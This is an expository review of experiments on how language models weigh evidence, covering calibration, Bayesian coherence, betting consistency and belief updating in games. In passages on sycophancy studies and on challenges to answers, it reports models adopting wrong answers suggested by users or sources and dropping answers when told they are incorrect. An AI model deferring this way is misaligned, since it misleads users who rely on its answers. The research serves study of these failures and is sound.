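For GSM8K, lucky evidence was a solution with faulty working and the correct final number.

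The models gave an answer and stated their confidence between 0 and 1, with no worked examples in the prompt. Kim and colleagues also measured confidence by token probability and by repeated sampling. They applied the probability norm by comparing average confidence with and without a passage. Sound evidence should raise confidence, evidence against the answer should lower it, and irrelevant text should not change it. They applied the calibration norm using accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE).

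### What the passages did to confidence and accuracy

Each cell below gives average stated confidence, then accuracy.

| Evidence | GPT-3.5, SciQ | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | GPT-3.5, GSM8K | GPT-4o, SciQ | GPT-4o, TriviaQA | GPT-4o, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 / 0.670 | 0.827 / 0.846 | 0.740 / 0.078 | 0.925 / 0.730 | 0.915 / 0.940 | 0.924 / 0.240 |
| Sound | 0.943 / 0.841 | 0.922 / 0.879 | 0.998 / 0.951 | 0.986 / 0.915 | 0.933 / 0.960 | 0.991 / 0.970 |
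| Incomplete | 0.928 / 0.770 | 0.897 / 0.860 | 0.960 / 0.666 | 0.948 / 0.820 | 0.909 / 0.945 | 0.960 / 0.774 |
| Contradictory | 0.945 / 0.847 | 0.925 / 0.869 | 0.949 / 0.777 | 0.977 / 0.905 | 0.926 / 0.955 | 0.957 / 0.960 |
| False | 0.827 / 0.572 | 0.797 / 0.702 | 0.931 / 0.023 | 0.875 / 0.675 | 0.866 / 0.860 | 0.883 / 0.165 |
| Lucky | 0.835 / 0.854 | 0.818 / 0.971 | 0.988 / 0.843 | 0.902 / 0.880 | 0.895 / 0.990 | 0.830 / 0.540 |
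| Irrelevant | 0.714 / 0.530 | 0.690 / 0.698 | 0.765 / 0.066 | 0.861 / 0.700 | 0.878 / 0.935 | 0.890 / 0.195 |

Sound evidence raised both confidence and accuracy in every column. The effect was largest on GSM8K, where GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.8% to 95.1% when it was given the solution, and its ECE fell from 0.662 to 0.048. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models satisfy both norms when the evidence is sound. That conclusion is generous, because a rise shows only that the models moved in the right direction. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5's confidence rose by 9.5 percentage points while its accuracy rose by 3.3, and its ECE worsened from 0.035 to 0.058.

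GPT-3.5 showed a similar weakness when the evidence was incomplete. With half a worked solution, it got a third of the GSM8K problems wrong, against 5% with the whole solution, but its confidence fell by less than 4 points. On SciQ and TriviaQA, contradictory evidence had nearly the same effect as sound evidence. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models filtered out the false sentences, which is plausible because the true ones outnumbered them two to one.

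False evidence produced the experiment's worst result, an ECE of 0.911 for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, where its average confidence was 0.931 and its accuracy was 0.023. GPT-4o's confidence fell by 4 to 5 points on all three collections. Kim and colleagues count this as the only case in which stated confidence behaved as disconfirmation requires.

Irrelevant text should not have changed the models' confidence, but it lowered the average in five of the six columns. GPT-3.5's average fell by almost 14 points on both SciQ and TriviaQA. The drop was smaller when the text came from a different field than the question.

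Whether this breaches the probability norm, as it appears to, depends on how the model interprets the text. People who attach a passage to a question usually expect it to help, so if the passage doesn't mention the answer the model favoured, that can count against the answer. Suppose passages omit the right answer 40% of the time and any particular wrong answer 90% of the time. An omission then has a likelihood ratio of 0.44 and lowers a credence of 0.85 to 0.72, close to the 0.714 that GPT-3.5 reported on SciQ. These rates are invented, but this interpretation would explain why passages from distant fields had less effect. A paragraph on plant roots under a biology question could be an attempt to help, whereas one on car tyres is obviously a mix-up.

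A simpler explanation is that the irrelevant paragraphs distract the models. Accuracy fell in all six columns too, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on SciQ fell by 14 points, about as much as its confidence. A paragraph about a flat tyre apparently makes GPT-3.5 less likely to answer a question about animal cells correctly. Lower confidence would then breach the probability norm as Kim and colleagues apply it, but be reasonable by the calibration norm.

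### Lucky evidence

Lucky evidence on TriviaQA raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 0.846 to 0.971, but its average confidence hardly changed, going from 0.827 to 0.818. The model was well calibrated without any passage, with an ECE of 0.035, but its ECE rose to 0.153 with the lucky passages. All of that error is underconfidence, because accuracy minus average confidence is also 0.153. GPT-4o followed the same pattern, with its ECE rising from 0.037 to 0.095.

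By the probability norm, it is sensible to be less sure after reading someone's vague memory than after reading a textbook. The models' stated confidence was indeed lower with lucky evidence than with sound evidence in all six columns, by 1 to 16 points. Kim and colleagues nevertheless report no significant difference in stated confidence between reliable and unreliable evidence, and conclude that the models fail to notice unreliability. The averages support this only if one compares lucky evidence with no evidence. A paired t-test on the six differences between lucky and sound evidence gives a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect) of about 0.01. Token probabilities and repeated sampling support their conclusion better, since confidence measured in those ways rose slightly with lucky evidence, much as it did with sound evidence.

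The right size of the discount is a separate question. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, derive the Bayesian response to a source that proposes an answer. The evidence is that the source proposed the answer, so the likelihood ratio depends partly on how often the source would propose it when another answer is correct, and hence on which wrong answers the source tends to give.

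If a guesser is right 40% of the time and the wrong guesses are spread evenly over 20 alternatives, the chance of any particular wrong guess is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. A guess then has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.03, or 13.3 (11.2 decibans), which raises a credence of 0.83 to 0.98. But if two thirds of the wrong guesses go to one popular misconception, a guess that matches it has a ratio of 0.40/0.40 and is no evidence. So a poor source can be strong evidence on an open-ended question, and leaving confidence unchanged may discount a trivia guess too much. The passages didn't include how often such guesses are right or which mistakes guessers make, so a model that stayed at 0.82 and a model that went to 0.98 could both be coherent, with different assumptions about guessers.

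Only the frequencies favour the second model, and Kim and colleagues fixed the frequencies when they built the test. Every lucky passage contains the right answer, so the perfect strategy is to believe all of them. Outside the test, vague memories are often wrong. One can estimate how the same stated confidence would have looked with a mixture of right and wrong guesses. Assume that GPT-3.5's confidence stays at 0.818 on TriviaQA, and that a wrong guess reduces its accuracy to 0.702, as false passages did:

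| Share of guesses that are right | Accuracy | Confidence of 0.818 is |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the actual test) | 0.971 | 0.153 too low |
| 43% | 0.818 | right on average |
| 0% | 0.702 | 0.116 too high |

The model weighs evidence the same way in every row. Its calibration changes because the set of questions changes. The model answered each question separately, without information about the set and, unlike the forecaster in Dawid's theorem, without feedback on whether its answers were right.

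SciQ shows the same dependence without any assumptions. Lucky evidence again left GPT-3.5's confidence almost unchanged (0.851 to 0.835) and raised its accuracy (0.670 to 0.854). But GPT-3.5 had started overconfident on SciQ, so the higher accuracy brought it closer to its confidence, and the ECE fell from 0.180 to 0.071. On trivia, nearly the same reaction to nearly the same kind of evidence had made calibration worse.

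On GSM8K, when the solution had faulty working but a correct final number, GPT-3.5 got 84.3% of the problems right, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, got only 54.0%. GPT-4o was also less confident than it had been with no solution, at 0.830 against 0.924. It may have scored lower because it detected the faulty working, gave less weight to the final number and tried to work out a better answer. In ordinary use that would be a good approach, because faulty working usually leads to a wrong number.

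Anyone who claims that a model is well calibrated therefore needs to describe the evidence that came with the questions. GPT-3.5's ECE on GSM8K could have been anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.91, depending on how many of the worked solutions were false. If one solution in ten were false, the model's accuracy would be 0.858 and its average confidence 0.991.

This does not justify the model's confidence of 0.931 at an accuracy of 0.023. The model could not know how many solutions in the test were false, but it could check each solution for mistakes. A model that ignores a check it can perform is weighing its evidence badly, whatever the distribution of questions. Kawada and Kellis give the example of a calculator that returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, where the correct answer is 127. Anyone who can do the sum has evidence against the calculator. In their own experiments, on problems with logical constraints,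 models adopted 93 to 100% of the invalid answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them.

### Confidence in an answer that changes

Kim and colleagues recorded the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, but the probability norm applies to credence in a single hypothesis before and after the evidence. If the passage changes the model's answer, the two recorded numbers concern different hypotheses, and the difference between them isn't a change in credence in either one.

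In the illustration in *From Evidence to Belief*, the model answers "mitochondria" with a confidence of 0.9 when given sound evidence, "chloroplasts" with 0.8 when given false evidence, and "tire" with 0.1 when given the passage about a tyre. Averaging the last two values mixes confidence in chloroplasts with confidence in tyres, and neither value is the model's credence in mitochondria.

A coherent reasoner could produce the following credences on reading that animals use chloroplasts:

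| | Mitochondria | Chloroplasts | Anything else | Recorded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the passage | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| After the passage | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.80 |

The recorded confidence is unchanged, even though the reasoner has treated the passage as 18.8 decibans of evidence for chloroplasts and its credence in mitochondria has fallen by 13.0 decibans. An experimenter who looked for disconfirmation in the last column would therefore not find it.

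The same analysis changes how to read the GSM8K result, in which false solutions raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 0.740 to 0.931. A solution that ends in 54 is evidence for 54, so for a model that hasn't detected the mistake, answering 54 with more confidence than it had in its earlier answer may have been a move in the right direction. The rise is therefore not clearly the failure to disconfirm that it looked like. The model should still have detected the mistake, and its calibration was terrible. A coherent model that gives 93% to a wrong number has at most 7% left for the correct one, so its credence in the correct answer may well have fallen.

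Lucky evidence on SciQ also produced large changes that the average confidence doesn't show. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by 18.4 points, so it must have switched from a wrong answer to the one in the passage on at least 18.4% of the questions. Its credence in the right answer probably rose a great deal on those questions. But the average confidence of 0.835 makes it look as if the passages had no effect on the model's beliefs.

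A better test would ask for the probability of the same answer with and without the passage, for example "How likely is it that the answer is mitochondria?" This would also remove an ambiguity with irrelevant text, where a change from "mitochondria" at 0.9 to "tire" at 0.1 may be a misreading of the task rather than a change in confidence about biology.

### What averages and definitions leave out

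The study's significance tests compare averages, one for each combination of model and collection, so each test uses six pairs of numbers. With false evidence, stated confidence fell in five of the six combinations, by 0.194 in total, and rose by 0.191 in the sixth, GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. The p-value is 0.99 because the rise almost exactly cancelled the falls, so it is not evidence that the models ignored the passages.

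Averages can also hide errors within a column. With irrelevant text on TriviaQA, GPT-3.5's average confidence (0.690) was close to its accuracy (0.698), but its ECE was 0.125, so it must have been too confident in some groups of answers and not confident enough in others. Similarly, an average change of zero could come from a correct update on every question, no updates at all, or large mistakes in both directions.

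Testing the probability norm by whether credence rises or falls has a more basic difficulty. A model whose credence in a hypothesis falls after reading a passage has not violated the definition of confirmation, because for that model the passage disconfirmed the hypothesis. To turn the definition into a test, someone else has to decide which passages ought to confirm what, as the experimenters did when they labelled the passages. Few people would disagree with their labels for the sound science passages. But the right reaction to a vague memory or an off-topic paragraph depends on assumptions about who writes such things and why, and the probability norm does not supply those assumptions.

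Kim and colleagues take the calibration norm from Williamson but measure it with ECE. Williamson's norm depends on the agent's evidence about chances, and the models had no evidence about how the experimenters chose the passages. A confidence of 0.818 in answers that were right 97.1% of the time therefore counts as miscalibrated under ECE but does not necessarily violate Williamson's norm.

### Stronger and weaker evidence

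A separate test used pairs of passages that both contained the right answer and differed in how much trust they deserved. Kim and colleagues varied one feature at a time:

- Source: a reputable authority, or an anonymous online post or private individual.
- Detail: a specific account, or general remarks related to the question.
- Recency: recent findings, or older ones.
- Experiment: a controlled experiment, or a witness who saw the answer without one.

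They used only SciQ for this, because science questions suit such variations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o stated higher confidence when given the stronger version (p = 0.015), but the probabilities they assigned to the answer's tokens did not follow the strength of the evidence. The stronger version did not always improve accuracy or lower the ECE, which is unsurprising because both versions contain the answer.

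The stated confidences are the study's best evidence that the models respond to reliability, but the test checks only which of the two is higher. A model would pass if its confidence rose from 0.90 with the anonymous post to either 0.91 or 0.99 with the authority, although 0.91 and 0.99 differ by about 10 decibans. Without error rates for the sources, nobody can calculate which increase is right.

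The ranking within some of the pairs is also doubtful. Recent research is better evidence about a disputed question, but biologists settled long ago what mitochondria do, and an old finding that has survived decades of checking is at least as good as a new one. A model that ignored the date on settled questions would not be making a mistake. A detailed passage is more likely to come from someone who knows the subject, but it also contains more claims that could be wrong.

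Kim and colleagues suggest that the models handle unreliable evidence poorly because their training text is mostly correct and seldom shows a right answer reached by bad reasoning, so they don't learn to lower their confidence in such cases. They also find a bias towards golden evidence, the kind of annotated support that typically accompanies questions in datasets. The training explanation fits the high confidence that GPT-3.5 placed in false worked solutions. But it remains a conjecture, because the experiment used two finished OpenAI models and did not vary their training. It also fits the results for lucky evidence less well, since stated confidence was lower with lucky evidence than with sound evidence in every column.

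Because of cost, the study tested GPT-4o on only 200 questions per collection, so small differences are meaningless. For example, the model's fall in accuracy from 0.940 to 0.935 on TriviaQA with irrelevant text amounts to one question. The study used OpenAI's models for stated confidence because smaller open-source models often failed to reply in the required format. It also acknowledges that belief is hard to define, and adopts the Bayesian reading of it as a degree of confidence.

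### The same answer from different sources

Several experiments from 2026 avoid the problem of the changing hypothesis by fixing the suggested answer and varying only its source. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added a sentence such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)" to four-option exam questions, and in other versions replaced the professor with the user's friend or dog. They tested three small open models (2 to 3 billion parameters) and let each reason before answering. For 800 combinations of question and suggested answer, they ran every version 200 or 500 times and measured how the log-odds of that answer changed.

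The models behaved like Bayesians in two ways. The suggestion added about the same amount to the log-odds of the suggested answer whether its probability had started at 0.1 or 0.9, as a fixed piece of evidence should. The relative probabilities of the other three options also stayed roughly the same, as they should when the evidence bears only on the suggested one. But the amount added depended little on how reliable the source was. The professor had more influence than the friend, but the friend had almost exactly as much influence as the dog.

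Guo and colleagues then stated the source's accuracy, so that the correct update could be calculated. If a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, its suggestion has a likelihood ratio of 3r/(1 − r). At 90% accuracy that is 27, or 14.3 decibans. At 25%, which is chance, the ratio is 1 and the suggestion should have no effect. Below 25% it should count against the suggested answer. The two models in this test, from the Qwen and Gemma families, moved substantially towards the suggested answer at 25%, and still did so when the prompt gave the source an accuracy of zero. They were able to move away from an option, since "the answer is not (X)" did lower the probability of X.

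This is much clearer evidence of a violation of the probability norm than anything in the quiz experiment, because the hypothesis stays the same and the right update is known. However, it comes from very small models, and Kawada and Kellis found a different pattern in arithmetic. There, a suggestion added to the log-odds of one answer but also weakened the model's existing preferences among answers to between 0.20 and 0.65 of their original strength. A Bayesian would keep them at full strength. If preferences kept 0.4 of their strength, a correct answer that was 10 decibans ahead of the suggested one would be only 4 decibans ahead, before counting the suggestion itself. The corresponding figures in Guo and colleagues' data are between 0.9 and 1.1. The studies used different tasks and measured probabilities differently, so they may not really conflict.

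Larger or better-known models do respond to stated reliability, though unevenly. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models adopt the same wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy of its source rises, and that an official result from a lookup tool is particularly persuasive. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) compared four models, whose rates of deferring to a wrong suggestion were as follows:

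| Model | Source "20% reliable" | Source "50% reliable" | Source "90% reliable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma responded strongly to the stated figure, and Qwen did not respond to it. The prompts in these experiments give the source's reliability, but a model usually has to infer it, as it did with the vague memories in the quiz experiment. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarises 2026 results from Ashkinaze and colleagues, who found that models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability.

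*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* makes no claim about which models relied too much on the source. The suggestion was always wrong, which may make Gemma's rate of 58.6% look worse than GPT's 9.6%, but the models did not have that information. To judge whether a model relied too much on the source, we would need its confidence before it saw the suggestion. Suppose a four-option question comes with a suggestion from a source that is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly. Suppose also that the model initially favors a different answer and divides the remaining probability equally among the other three. If it gave its own answer a probability of 0.99, it should now give the suggested one only 0.08 and keep its own, but if it gave its own answer 0.60, it should give the suggested one 0.81 and switch.

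## Checking a model's updates against its own probabilities

Guo and colleagues could calculate the right update because their prompt stated how often the source was right. Most prompts contain no such figure, but an experimenter can ask the model for one. The experimenter separately obtains four numbers: the model's prior for a hypothesis, the probability it gives the evidence if the hypothesis is true, the same probability if the hypothesis is false, and its posterior. By Bayes' theorem, the first three determine the fourth. If the model reports a different posterior, its probabilities are inconsistent, and the experimenter can tell this without knowing whether the hypothesis is true.

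Suppose a model reads a patient's age and weight and assigns diabetes a probability of 0.30. It estimates that 60% of such patients with diabetes would have a high glucose reading, as would 20% of those without. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the prior odds of 3/7 should become 9/7, a posterior probability of 0.56. The experimenter then shows the model a high reading, and it reports 0.45. Its log-odds have risen by 2.8 decibans instead of the 4.8 that its own likelihoods imply, so it has updated too little by its own estimates.

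The mismatch does not show which number is wrong. A posterior of 0.45 would be correct if the prior were 0.21, or if 38% rather than 60% of patients with diabetes had a high reading.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed checks of this general kind for systems whose answers people cannot easily verify, such as neural networks that evaluate chess positions and models that forecast future events.

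### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, 2025) ran the test on base models from five families, the largest with almost 15 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote the material, which covers ten categories. Each category has at least five candidates, twenty statements that might favour some of them, and three opening passages of conversation. In the template the researchers gave GPT-4o, the category is novelists, the candidates include Jane Austen and Charles Dickens, and one statement is "I prefer reading subtle irony."

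The prior for Austen is the probability that the model gives her name after the words "My favourite author is". The posterior is the same probability when the statement about irony comes first. The likelihood is the probability of "subtle irony" after "I prefer reading" in a prompt that names Austen as the favourite author. The experimenters took each measurement in a separate run, so the model had no access to its earlier answers.

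Imran and colleagues compared two candidates at a time, since anyone could be a favourite author. For Austen against Dickens, the expected update is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and the observed update is the change in the log-odds between the two names. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates. They calculated it over 6,460 combinations of pair, statement and opening passage. These are not independent tests, because five candidates form ten pairs, and four of those comparisons determine the other six.

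The table gives results for a smaller and a larger model from each family. The slope is for the line that best predicts the observed update from the expected one, and a perfect Bayesian would have a slope of 1.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 | 64% and 68% |
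| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 | 64% and 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 | 70% and 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 | 74% and 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 | 74% and 76% |

Larger models were more coherent, with a correlation of 0.906 between the coefficient and the logarithm of model size across all the models tested. On four of six common benchmarks, models that scored higher also had higher coefficients. Even the best model updated in the wrong direction, judged by its own likelihoods, about a quarter of the time.

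The correlation coefficient can be high even when the updates are the wrong size, because multiplying all the updates by the same positive number does not change it. If every update were 40% of the expected size, the coefficient would be 1 and the slope would be 0.4. Evidence worth 10 decibans should raise a credence of 0.5 to 0.91, but this model would raise it only to 0.72.

The slopes in the table understate the size of the updates because scatter also lowers them. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the spread of the observed updates to that of the expected updates. Dividing the slope by the correlation gives this ratio. For the largest Qwen model, it is 0.482 / 0.743 = 0.65, so the model's updates were typically about 65% as large as its likelihoods implied. The ratio ranges from 50% to 74% across the ten models in the table. All of them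 underreacted relative to their own likelihoods, but by less than a slope of 0.3 or 0.5 suggests.

Imran and colleagues do not know why. They found a lower slope for statements whose exact wording had a low probability under the models. One possible reason is that the probability of a long sentence depends on many choices of wording that have little to do with anyone's favourite author. These choices would add noise to the expected updates and flatten the line.

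It is also doubtful that these numbers are credences. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a language model's probabilities concern the next token, not the strength of a belief. That difference could affect the result of this test. The prior and the likelihood describe texts that name the author first, but the posterior describes texts that mention irony first. Someone who has just named Austen may not bother to add that they like irony, whereas someone who begins with irony may well go on to name her. A model that predicted human writing perfectly could therefore fail the test, because the order in which people say things carries information.

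### A disagreement about larger models

According to Imran and colleagues, Fluri's group found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, although GPT-4 did better on other consistency checks. Fluri's group blamed the reversal curse, the tendency of a model trained on "A is B" not to learn "B is A". Imran and colleagues reply that the curse should have spoiled their own results too. They suspect the scoring method instead, because a measure based on the size of the error can penalise a model for making confident predictions.

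In an appendix, they show this for the mean squared difference between expected and observed updates. If a model gives every token the same probability, its expected and observed updates are both 0, so it gets a perfect score of 0 even though its predictions are uninformative. Less extreme cases have the same problem. Suppose one model's likelihoods imply a 2-deciban update and it doesn't update, while another's imply a 20-deciban update and it updates by 16. The first has a squared error of 4 and the second 16, although the second made 80% of its expected update and the first made none.

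This explanation is plausible, but Imran and colleagues did not rescore the earlier data to test it. Their models also differed from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained further after pretraining. Comparing only two models gives weak evidence about the effect of model size. Replacing the squared error with a correlation also removes the penalty for updates of the wrong size, so the slope has to be reported too.

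### Diagnoses, bets and challenges

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested seven models that had received further training, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 767 patient records from a diabetes dataset and randomly split each patient's measurements into two sets. After giving the model the first set, they took its prior from the probabilities of the answer tokens T (diabetic) and F (not diabetic). They then gave it the second set and measured its posterior in the same way. They also obtained the model's likelihoods for the second set and calculated the posterior these implied.

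The mean squared difference between the reported and implied posteriors was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other six models. The square root of this measure gives a typical gap of 0.24 for Llama and about 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst of the seven. The paper's abstract puts the largest average difference at 30%. That figure and the 0.50 can both be right because squaring gives large gaps more weight. For example, if a model were off by 0.83 on 36% of patients and exactly right on the rest, its average difference would be 0.30 and its mean squared difference 0.25.

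The records include the actual diagnoses, which help to locate the fault. For every model except GPT-4o, the reported posterior predicted the diagnosis worse than both the implied posterior and the prior. Six of the seven models would therefore have made better predictions if they had ignored the second set of measurements, or if the final step had been calculated from their own probabilities.

In this test, models with more coherent updates also tended to be better calibrated. The rank correlation was 0.96, which for seven models means that the two rankings differed only in the order of two neighbours. An overconfident posterior could easily produce both faults, since it would be far from both the implied posterior and the frequencies.

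Calibration was a much poorer guide to whether the models acted on their probabilities. Pal and colleagues asked the models for the probabilities of 366 future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then gave each model an imaginary $100 to bet, with odds based on the site's own forecasts. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.55 and the site gives it 0.45, the model should bet about $18 on the event to maximise the expected logarithm of its money.

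No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its own probability favoured, and the GPT models bet on the other side on most questions. Most models' stakes were further from the best stakes for logarithmic utility than stakes of zero would have been. GPT-4o and both Gemini models had bet perfectly on the toss of a fair coin, so the cause was not simply an inability to work out a bet.

The market's forecast is evidence, and the models received it only when they were asked to bet. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.70 could reasonably lower it to 0.50 when told that the market's forecast is 0.45. It should then bet less, but still on the event, so moving toward the market's forecast does not explain bets on the wrong side. Some of those bets might reflect a new estimate, because the betting prompt told the models to form their own estimate and allowed them to reason, whereas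 the token probabilities came from one-letter answers. But the mismatch also appeared with stated probabilities, which the models gave after analysing the question.

In the third test, the experimenters challenged the model's answers, for example by telling it that its answer was incorrect, and recorded whether it kept them. If a challenge always carries the same weight of evidence, a coherent reasoner should keep its confident answers more often than its less confident ones. Pal and colleagues measured this with the rank correlation between confidence and how often the model kept its answer. When they measured confidence by token probability, the correlation, averaged over four sets of questions, ranged from 0.04 for Llama to 0.88 for GPT-4o mini.

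The result could depend heavily on how confidence is measured. On short factual questions, the correlation between Llama's confidence and how often it kept its answers when challenged was −0.89 using token probability, so Llama tended to abandon the answers it was surest of. Using repeated sampling, the correlation on the same questions was 0.64. One would have to decide which measure represents Llama's credence before calling its reaction to challenges incoherent.

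The rank correlation between calibration and sensible betting ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, depending on how the experimenters measured confidence and what they told the model to maximise. For reactions to challenges, the correlation was 0.16 when they measured confidence by token probability and 0.45 when they used repeated sampling. With only seven models, a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.46 would arise by chance about 30% of the time, so the negative values, which surprised Pal and colleagues, do not establish that well-calibrated models bet worse. Still, the data show that a good calibration score gives little assurance that a model will act on its stated probabilities.

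### Updates that shrink over a long game

Each of these tests involves a single update, but a model may weigh the first piece of evidence well and the tenth badly. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models play a simple game repeatedly against an opponent of one of two types. In each round, both players chose action A or B. The prompt gave the rate at which each type chose A, for example 28% for the first type and 63% for the second. At these rates, each A is 3.5 decibans of evidence for the second type and each B is 2.9 decibans for the first, in every round.

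This version of the test is stricter than a self-consistency check because the prompt supplies the correct likelihoods. The experimenters measured the model's beliefs by asking it and with a probe, a simple linear formula trained to predict the opponent's type from the model's internal activity just before it chose an action.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the probe's estimates at first changed by about the right amount, with a slope near 1. The slope fell to less than half its initial value by round 10, so Llama increasingly underreacted to new evidence, though its updates were not generally in the wrong direction. The models' stated answers were less Bayesian than the probe's estimates in the early rounds, and they also got worse over time.

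The updates also shrank in other models and games, including a variant of poker and a word game in which one player has a secret identity. The correct likelihoods in those games are unknown, so the experimenters used a model's own probabilities for each action, given each card or identity the opponent might have. The test in those games is therefore again one of self-consistency.

A model would produce this pattern if it tracked the share of A's instead of the total evidence. The tenth action can change that share by at most a tenth, so its updates would shrink as actions accumulate. Updates should shrink this way when the strategy is completely unknown, but when the prompt describes the only two possible types, the tenth A should count as much as the first. This explanation is a conjecture, and the probe may account for some of the shrinkage if a linear formula cannot track very strong beliefs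 accurately.

The probe also might not reveal the belief that the model acts on. It is trained to give the best linear estimate of the truth from the model's internal activity, and Sobotka and colleagues found that the models often failed to use this information. In a version of the game with known payoffs, the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. The same was true of the models' stated beliefs, which fits the results on betting. Newer models did better but still showed a gap between belief and action. GPT-5.4 mini nearly closed this gap in games with two actions, but not in games with three.

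### Likelihoods of exactly zero

Cao and colleagues (2019) had people read about a man and a woman who work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Participants estimated how likely it was that the man was the doctor, learned that one of the two had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. They also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. Their second estimates were close to what Bayes' rule gives from their other answers. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) gave this task to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 420 conversations per model.

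The models also came close to their implied posteriors, but mainly because of a ceiling effect. In 99 to 100% of trials, they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%, which made the likelihood ratio infinite and the implied posterior 100%, whatever the prior. The test could therefore measure almost nothing, because nearly all the correct answers were at the top of the scale, where large differences in evidence make little difference to the answer.

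Suppose the 0% was a rounded figure, and the model really thought that 40% of doctors and 0.4% of nurses perform surgery. Learning that someone performs surgery would then provide 20 decibans of evidence that they are a doctor, which should raise a prior of 0.67 to 0.995. A model that reported 0.95 would be only 4.5 percentage points too low, which Vitali and Banaji could reasonably call a minute difference in practice. But measured in decibans, it would have made only about half of the update its likelihoods imply.

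The order of the questions also affected the result. Claude's 210 posteriors were all exactly 1 when it estimated the likelihoods first, but its median posterior was 0.95 when it estimated them last. The effect was also large for GPT-4o but smaller for people. The models could see the whole conversation, so when the likelihoods came first, Claude could see its earlier answer that no nurses perform surgery when it gave its posterior. Imran and colleagues avoided this influence by measuring each quantity in a separate run.

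In a second experiment, the models worked through a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant. They then read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that "Person X" thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-4o's median rating of this statement was 2 for each of intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness, and Claude's was 1. People had given medians of 3 to 4. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the models condemned someone for using the kind of reasoning they had just used.

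But the models' low ratings for accuracy are coherent with their own likelihoods. If nurses never perform surgery, as those likelihoods imply, then anyone who has performed it must be a doctor, so the man and the woman are equally likely to be doctors and Person X is wrong. The charge of hypocrisy fits people better, since they tended to think that some nurses do perform surgery, which made the base rates still relevant. The models' harsh ratings for fairness may have other causes, such as training against stereotypes.

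Claude's 210 posteriors of exactly 1 agree with its likelihoods, so they pass the test. But if even a few nurses perform surgery, the likelihood of zero is false and the certainty is unjustified. The overconfident forecaster who took 60% and 40% for 90% and 10% would also pass, because the test would calculate the expected answer from the forecaster's own wrong figures.

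## Coins, urns and hidden quantities with a known correct posterior

The overconfident forecaster can pass a self-consistency test but would fail a test based on a game of chance. In such a game, the experimenter sets the prior and the likelihoods and tells the player what they are. Anyone who believes the experimenter and applies Bayes' theorem reaches the same posterior. Over many repetitions, that posterior also equals the share of cases in which the hypothesis is true.

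### Chips from a bag

The psychologist Ward Edwards looked for the simplest possible game of this kind and chose bags of poker chips, as he explains in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (1965). Suppose one bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds 30% red and 70% blue. The experimenter tosses a coin to choose a bag, then draws chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. After each draw, the player estimates the probability that the chosen bag is the mostly red one.

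A red chip has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, which is 3.7 decibans in favour of the mostly red bag. A blue chip is 3.7 decibans against it. Suppose the first three chips are red, red and blue:

| Chips seen | Total evidence (decibans) | Correct credence | Credence if each chip counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Red | 3.7 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Red, red | 7.4 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
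| Red, red, blue | 3.7 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

In 10,000 games, each bag comes up about 5,000 times. The mostly red bag gives red, red, blue with probability 0.147, or in about 735 games, and the other bag with probability 0.063, or in about 315. So the mostly red bag is used in 735 of the 1,050 games that start this way, or 70%. Under both norms, a player who has seen these chips should therefore give that bag a probability of 0.70. The experimenter has to check calibration separately for each sequence of chips, because a player who always said 0.5 would also have a perfect ECE over all the games.

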